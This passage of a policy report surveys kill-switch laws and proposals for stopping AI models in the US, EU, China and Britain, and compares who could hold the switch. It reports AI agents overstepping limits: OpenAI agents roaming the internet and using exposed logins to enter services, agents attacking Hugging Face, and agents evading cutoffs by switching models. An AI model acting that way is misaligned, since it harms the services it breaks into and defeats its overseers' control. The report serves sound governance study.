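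The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also reported the $20 million maximum. That comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a model would take in more than it could be fined. The department would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. It might act faster by asking the Attorney General to go to court, since a company that ignores a judge's order risks further penalties for contempt.

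The draft also makes an exception for a minor violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a switch works on a model's Nvidia and Trainium replicas but a software bug leaves the TPU replicas running. On a literal reading, the company could take 30 days to fix the bug without breaking the law. That is reasonable for a fault found in a drill but not for one found during an attack, and the draft does not distinguish between them.

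### Chipmakers and hosts outside the bill

H.R. 9917 specifies what a developer must be able to do and lets the company choose the technology. It is hardware-independent in the sense that a developer must be able to stop inference whether the model runs on GPUs, TPUs or Trainium chips. A serving-layer switch would probably be enough, and the bill would not require the licences or security processors that chip designers have proposed.

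The bill's duties fall on companies that offer models. Nvidia and AMD would have none merely for making the chips. SpaceX would have none merely for renting processors to Anthropic at Colossus 1, because that is not the same as operating the model or offering it to users. Homeland Security could order Anthropic to stop Claude there, but this bill would not let it order SpaceX to cut the power.

Cloud platforms are a harder case. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, so it might qualify as a covered company if it earned at least $500 million from the model in a year. The secretary could then send separate orders to Anthropic and Amazon. A platform that earned less would not be covered, so the developer would have to ask it to cut off access, as Anthropic asked Amazon in June.

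This arrangement works while the developer is willing to comply and still controls its systems. If an agent had taken over the developer's administrator accounts, the secretary could fine the developer for an order it was unable to obey, but could not use this law to order the building's owner to act. If the weights had been stolen, there might be no covered company to receive the order.

### How far the bill has got

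According to PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, H.R. 9917 had at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, including two Republicans, and the House had held no recorded vote on it. At a conference on 8 October, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, joined Lieu in supporting a kill-switch requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Both thought targeted legislation might pass between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January.

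On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. The bill was still in committee on 26 November. If it does not become law before this Congress ends, it lapses and Lieu will have to introduce it again.

### The export-control power used in June

Until Congress acts, the June order is the main American precedent. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also identifies that act as the probable basis. Both conclusions are inferences, because the government had published neither the order nor its legal reasoning.

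The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security, the law allows these letters for activities that Commerce finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The regulations also allow them where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. iTnews reported that officials had seen this risk in Anthropic's models.

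The June letter's breadth makes it doubtful. Just Security calls it unprecedented and notes that no export control had previously applied to the models. The legal argument also depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but customers never receive them. The government could instead argue that the model's answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use cyberweapons. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably withhold the dangerous ones, which was the fact in dispute.

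The third possibility is that using a model remotely is itself an export. Regulators have not traditionally treated foreign customers' use of American online software this way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. This argument is good but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

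A company has few ways to challenge such a letter in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to argue that an agency acted arbitrarily. Anthropic could still have claimed that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but keeping the models running meanwhile would have been a large risk, because wilful violations can lead to fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, apparently before any court had considered these questions.

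As a kill switch, the export power applies to the model on every cloud and make of chip, because the licence requirement falls on the company that provides access. Commerce can also use it on the basis of risk alone, whereas Homeland Security could issue an emergency order under H.R. 9917 only after a covered incident had occurred. But the power restricts who may receive something, so the replicas can keep running for permitted users, and an incident entirely within the United States might give Commerce no export to control.

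### Other bills in Congress

On 15 September, one more representative from each party signed on to Lieu's bill in the House. The next day, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection stopped only the shortcut, and senators did not vote on the bill itself, though NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* describes the proposal as rejected. The day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance.

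Kennedy's bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch, and would let the company decide whether to use it. This avoids giving a politician control over private systems. The bill would have made no difference in June, when Anthropic already had a working switch and the dispute was over whether to use it.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would give the Commerce Department a shutdown-like power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. The secretary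 could act before a disaster. But suspending development is different from ending inference. A company could stop training its next model while thousands of replicas of the current one kept serving customers.

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep stricter state laws, but a week later the sponsors had not released the new text. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include kill switches, but the ban on new audit requirements might have prevented a state from requiring independent tests of one.

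The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop ways to discover and control AI agents, WLRN reports. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the bill on 9 September and had not formally introduced it a week later. NIST's guidelines would cover tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring what they do and deciding whether that falls within accepted uses. The bill would not give any official the power to order a shutdown, but organisations that followed the guidelines would be more likely to have an accurate list of what they needed to stop.

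### California's change of direction

California's Senate Bill 1047, which came close to becoming law in 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and shutting down the model and all its derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown.

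Unlike H.R. 9917, SB 1047 would also have imposed a duty on the owners of large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the owner would have needed to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using to train or run models. The duty would have applied directly to companies that rent out clusters, such as SpaceX, regardless of the make of chip.

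Even so, the duty was designed for training. A thief who rented 50 chips to run one stolen replica would probably not use enough computing power to trigger it. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips would take about 63 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered an immediate shutdown. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to build a kill switch.

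His executive order of September 2026, N-9-26, revives the idea in non-binding form by directing experts to develop guidance that includes emergency shutoffs. NDTV Profit reports that the proposals call for independent testing but leave open whether companies or regulators would activate the shutoffs. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but generally needs legislation to place a new duty on private companies.

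On 23 September, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek ordered state officials to develop safeguards for buying AI, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk. A state can write such a requirement into its contracts without creating a new legal duty, but the requirement would cover only the systems the state buys.

### Stopping and withdrawing AI in the European Union

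The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is already law and treats applications and models separately. Article 14 requires high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants or helps control critical infrastructure, to be designed so that a human overseer can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Organisations using such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and national authorities can order its supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it.

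These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The stop button has to work whatever chip the application uses, but it stops only the application, not the model behind it. If a hospital halted a triage tool built on a large language model, the tool would stop giving advice, but the same model replicas would keep serving other customers.

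The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, such as Claude and the models behind ChatGPT. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

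The procedure does not suit an emergency that unfolds in minutes. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the provider can offer binding commitments instead. Providers can challenge binding Commission decisions in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not in itself suspend the decision.

Article 93 covers a model on any make of chip and on every cloud through which its provider offers it in the EU. However, the power concerns the model's availability on the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking European customers while replicas inside Europe served people elsewhere. To shut down those replicas, the Commission would need a recall that explicitly required disabling them. Recalling an open-weight model would have little practical effect once people had downloaded it.

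### China and Britain

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it, and to correct the model. Providers must also restrict, suspend or end service to users who use it to break the law. If a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. For services offered from abroad, the national internet regulator can have other organisations take technical measures, which in practice could mean blocking access.

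The trigger is a breach of the law, including its rules on political content, rather than a loss of control specifically. The measures also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to a company's internal agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face. A separate provision of China's Cybersecurity Law is closer to an emergency switch. It lets authorities restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. This would isolate machines of any make, as well as all other network users in the area.

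Britain has no statute specifically on shutting down AI models. The amendment that NEPIC described would have let the government shut down a system or a data centre. However, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow the authorities to take or destroy property, so they could probably cover a data centre running a dangerous model.

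Ministers can make the regulations only if the need is urgent, existing laws are inadequate or too slow, and the regulations are proportionate. The regulations lapse within seven days of going before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers could name the building's operator or its network companies as well as the developer, which would help if the developer had lost control. Ministers would have no authority over replicas in other countries.

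### The legal texts compared

A dash in the table means that the text, or its sponsors' published description of it, does not settle the point.

| Legal text and status | Who decides | Trigger | What must stop | Review | Reach across several clouds and chip types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act; in House committee on 26 November 2026 | Homeland Security secretary | A covered incident outside testing | Inference, access or the whole model | 48-hour petition; appeals court | Yes, for copies the developer can stop |
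| AI Emergency Button Act; Senate shortcut blocked on 16 September 2026 | Developer | Developer's judgement | The developer's model | – | Probably, for copies the developer controls |
| FRONTIER Act; in House committee | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | AI development | – | Development anywhere in the company; running replicas uncertain |
| Stop Rogue AI Act; announced on 9 September 2026 | Organisations using agents | Use outside accepted limits | Individual agents | No order to review | Only where organisations adopt the guidelines |
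| Export-control law; used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Risk under export rules | Unlicensed access or transfer | Very limited | Yes for access; replicas may keep running |
| California order N-9-26; September 2026 | – | – | Nothing yet | – | No binding effect on companies |
| California SB 1047; vetoed in 2024 | Developer or cluster owner | Conditions set in advance by the developer | Training and copies under the developer's control; customers' machines | Courts | Yes, including large computing sites in its scope |
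| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; duties start in December 2027 | Human overseer or national authority | Danger or breach of the rules | One application | National courts | Any chip, but the underlying model keeps running |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | Breach of the rules or systemic risk | Availability in the EU | EU courts | Yes within the EU market |
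| China's generative AI measures; in force since 2023 | Provider or regulators | Illegal content or breach of the rules | Public service in mainland China | Administrative appeal and courts | Yes for public services; internal use excluded |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act; in force | Ministers | Emergency threatening serious damage | Whatever the regulations specify | Parliament and courts | Possibly, for sites in Britain |

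## Arguments over who should hold the switch

The laws and bills give the decision to different people, from a developer to a government minister, but few of them could carry it out alone. Homeland Security might order Anthropic to stop Claude, but the staff who can stop it work for Anthropic, its cloud partners and the companies that own the data centres. In *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call whoever has technical control of a switch its "intervention owner". They suggest that officials establish where the incident is coming from, which control would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that control, how to reach them, and how to check that the control worked.

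### Seven possible holders

No single holder is well placed to do all of this. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, and those for the developer and the government agency are based partly on the Fable 5 suspension.

| Holder | Reach across chip types | Speed | What it knows | How it could abuse or lose the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every chip running its own service | Minutes to hours | What its model is doing, if monitoring works | Keeps a profitable model running; loses its administrator accounts |
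| Cloud provider | Every chip in its own cloud | Minutes to hours | Who rents which chips and how heavily they use them | Cuts off a competitor |
| Data-centre operator | Every chip in its buildings | Minutes | Where machines are and how much power they draw | Stops other tenants' work |
| Chipmaker | Only its own chips, but in any country | Minutes by command, hours or days by licence | Little, unless owners share data | Pressures customers; a thief steals its key |
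| Government agency | Every chip whose operator obeys | Hours to days | What companies and intelligence services report | Punishes a company it dislikes |
| Court | Every chip whose operator obeys | Hours to months | The evidence each side presents | Acts too late |
| International body | Chips in member states | Probably days or longer | What members and inspectors report | Members block a decision or ignore it |

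The developer usually knows the most about the system and can act fastest, but it also loses the most from a shutdown. Vermeer told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one", because stopping a system disrupts operations and weakens the developer's competitive position.

A developer also controls only its own model, and an agent may be able to use another company's. An agent combines a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch models when the first stops responding. If Anthropic cut off an agent, the agent's harness might continue with a model from Google or a Chinese developer.

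Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success. That may be true in the worst case, but an agent also needs a computer to run its harness and credentials for its tools, and investigators can often take these away. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough in the incidents so far.

A cloud provider sees less of what an agent is doing but more of the hardware. According to Ansari, providers already record which accelerators a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Software using such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and recognising a training run is much easier than recognising a dangerous agent among ordinary inference jobs. A customer cut off by one provider can also move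 to another.

A data center owner can cut the power to any make of chip but may not know what its tenants are running. A chipmaker could shut down its own chips in any country, but a hardware-independent shutdown would need every chipmaker to act together.

Agencies and courts normally have to work through these companies. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a more direct method to Hall, in which every data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message each minute "from the authorities". This would concentrate more power in one office than most designs would. A site with 220,000 chips would need about 3,700 messages a second, and an outage of little more than a minute at the authority could stop every chip that depended on it.

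### The case for public authority

Rep. Ted Lieu's argument for giving the government this power starts from the fact that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. According to his office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's agents operated unchecked on the internet for four days in July and used exposed logins to get into at least four services, which would have been a felony if a person had done it.

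The July attack is weak evidence for a government switch, however, because OpenAI's problem was failing to recognise the agents as its own, and a federal official would probably have known even less about them.

The incentives Vermeer describes are a better argument. Suppose a day's shutdown would cost a developer $50 million, and leaving the model on carries a 1% chance of $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the public would be better off with a shutdown. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, so it saves money by leaving the model on. A public authority could base its decision on the full $200 million. Higher legal liability might also correct the incentive, but only if the developer could afford to pay.

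Some people in the industry accept part of this case. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that society might eventually want rules on mandatory kill switches, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees. He told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. The delays in the June and July cases support his point about speed. But government authority could still be useful when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act.

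Thierer also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop there, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This could easily happen if the rules only required a company to own a switch. It would be less likely if inspectors ran unannounced drills and published how long each company took. His main comparison is with commercial drones, an industry he says is weak in America because of years of approvals. Those rules delayed products before they reached the market, whereas a kill switch mainly affects a product already in use, so the comparison is little help in judging how well a switch would work.

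His warning about abuse is harder to answer. Reason recalls a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. Many people now use AI models to find information and write, so an official who could turn off a model could also silence a service whose answers the government disliked. A narrow trigger and quick court review would reduce this risk but not remove it.

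### Unclear orders and unequal treatment

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who would trigger it, but their criticism applies more strongly to the other two questions because the bill doesn't define "shut down" and its list of incidents is broad.

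These gaps would slow the response in an emergency. Engineers ordered to shut down a model need to know whether the order covers internal copies and whether to erase the weights from memory, which could destroy evidence. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies have "no prayer" of operating a kill switch without the right policies.

Rozenshtein is more concerned about power being used without a standard. He describes the June order as a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, a federal judge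 had found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the company was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech.

Amazon's researchers had found a real jailbreak, so none of this proves that the Commerce Department acted out of spite. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the department would have treated another company the same way.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

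An outside assessment takes time, which an agency may not have during an attack. Congress could let the agency order a short stop, for example 72 hours, on its own authority. A court would then have to approve any extension, based on an independent assessment. This would limit the damage from an abusive order without delaying a justified one for court review.

### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

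Nvidia opposes kill switches inside chips, no matter who controls them. In August 2025 the company called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also said that medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars use its GPUs, so an attacker who gained control of a common switch could endanger people who have nothing to do with large AI models.

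The main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access to them. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year, according to CyberScoop. The CyberScoop article also uses the chip to argue against Lieu's bill, but concedes that the analogy has limits. The Clipper Chip put private messages at risk, whereas a stolen kill switch would mainly let someone stop other people's systems.

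The security objection is much stronger against a switch in every chip than against Lieu's bill. Under the bill, developers would keep operating their own controls, most of which already exist, whereas a chip-level switch would give attackers a new target.

Nvidia's objection to controls that work without the owner's knowledge and consent also combines secrecy with outside control, which designers can separate. A manufacturer could tell every buyer about an expiring licence before the sale. Nvidia already uses such licences in its software for virtual machines. That comparison does not defeat the objection, because customers choose the software and it leaves the physical chip untouched. But it does suggest that Nvidia's deeper concern is who controls the permission and whether the owner can refuse it.

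China raised the same concern as a buyer. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

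A seller's denial that its chips contain a kill switch is not enough for a buyer who cannot inspect the design. If Nvidia did give the US government a switch, many foreign customers would probably look for other suppliers. Computing could then move to chips without the switch, which would reduce its reach.

### American chip legislation

This dispute has strongly affected American policy, as the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows. Its sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* warned that the bill did not rule out remote kill switches.

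The Chip Security Act contains a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, quotes the clause in *The Chip Security Act*, its reply to Nvidia. Supporters now say that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause means only that the bill does not require them. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

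The bill would instead make companies keep track of exported chips. In one method, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

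In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it had passed one every year for half a century. The Korea Times reported in November, in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), that the Trump administration had discussed the bill and two related measures with lawmakers without endorsing them.

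Nvidia has also changed its position on tracking. An industry group that included the company had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server collects data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

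Software that only reads data cannot stop a chip, but it could help officials find one. Lieu supports both the Chip Security Act and his own AI Kill Switch Act. The two bills are consistent if chips help officials locate them and developers shut down the AI systems, though this arrangement would still not cover models run from stolen weights.

### Three keys out of five

Dividing the switch among several holders would partly answer the objection about single points of failure. Each holder would keep a share of a signing key, and a chip would act on a command only if enough holders signed it. The chip could check the combined signature with a single public key, so the same holders could control every make of chip whose manufacturer had built in that key.

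Suppose five holders share a switch, and any three can order a stop. They might be a developer, a chipmakers' association, two governments and an international body. If each is reachable with probability 0.9 and agrees to sign, the chance of reaching at least three is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

Suppose the shutdown key is split among five holders, any three of whom can order a stop. If each holder independently has a 90% chance of responding, the stop succeeds about 99.1% of the time. If an attacker independently has a 5% chance of having compromised each holder, the chance that the attacker controls at least three and can order a false stop is 0.12%. With only one holder, the figures would be 90% and 5%, so sharing the key makes the switch both more reliable and harder to abuse.

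| Signatures needed to stop | Chance that a genuine stop succeeds | Chance that a false stop is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

These figures assume that the holders fail independently. Five American companies could all receive the same government order, and five offices using the same software could have the same flaw. A 1% chance of one event compromising all five holders would raise the chance of a false stop under the three-signature rule from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The holders should therefore be in different countries and use different equipment, although they could then be harder to reach quickly.

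An expiring licence reverses the rule, because the holders sign to keep the system running. If a licence needs *m* of *n* signatures, *n* − *m* + 1 refusals stop the system. That means three refusals if three of five holders must sign, and two if four must sign. If all five must sign, any one holder can stop every chip.

A holder who cannot be reached has the same effect as one who refuses. If the holders renewed the licence daily and made only one attempt each time, about 0.86% of renewals would fail by accident under the three-signature rule, or roughly three a year. Under the four-signature rule, about 30 a year would fail. Repeated attempts before the deadline would reduce both numbers. Under the three-signature rule, a thief with three shares could keep issuing licences after the honest holders had refused.

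Open designs address a different worry, whether the chip responds only to the agreed key. Outside engineers could inspect a published root of trust such as OpenTitan for hidden commands, but they would still need evidence that the factory had followed the design. Neither protection is ready to use in a kill switch, since Ansari found no prototype of joint approval by several parties.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose extending shared control to the people an agent affects. Supporters and opponents spend a special currency, and the agent receives a signed licence for computing power only if the supporters' score exceeds the opponents' by a set margin. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who spend four units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 units, more than the five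 supporters combined, scores only 36.

This gives more weight to the number of people on each side than to their wealth, which might suit an agent that a city or research group runs for its members. It does not suit emergencies, and Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme. They consider the main unsolved problem to be that the agent itself could manipulate the voters.

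### An international pause button

A national switch leaves other countries dependent on whoever holds it. NEPIC complained that the June order cut Britain off from Anthropic's models without warning. But a British switch would not have restored access or stopped a foreign model from running abroad. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The title refers to systems built in the United States.

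In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah and colleagues propose an international "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above an agreed amount of computation. It would combine technical limits on chips, tracking of chips and their users, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. They argue that all three are necessary, like the legs of a tripod. They take nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models, and suggest that experts regularly review the computation limit because better algorithms will need less computation to reach the same ability.

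The pause button relies on a computing limit because officials can measure computation before a model becomes dangerous, whereas tests of a finished model may miss unknown risks. But it would be a poor kill switch, because an existing model could keep running without coming near the limit.

Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that governments have the political will or the technology. Ansari's review supports their caution about technology, since he finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, including hardware that measures and limits computation, are the least mature. An international body would also have to persuade governments to let outsiders stop chips on their territory. Such a body would probably be more useful for agreeing on standards, choosing key holders and checking compliance than for giving orders during an attack that lasts hours.

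### Surveys of experts and the public

No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample who should have the power to shut down an AI model. The closest is a Politico poll from September 2026, which Klaassen and Frazier cite. Six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half said development should be paused. People who hold both views might still not trust the Secretary of Homeland Security with a kill switch.

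TechRound asked AI governance experts, policy lawyers and technology specialists whether governments should have the legal power to switch off the most powerful models. It collected comments informally rather than drawing a sample, so the answers cannot show how common each view is among experts. A more useful survey would specify who would hold the switch, when they could use it and what a shutdown would disrupt, because people who support stopping a dangerous AI may feel differently about letting an official turn off a system their hospital uses.
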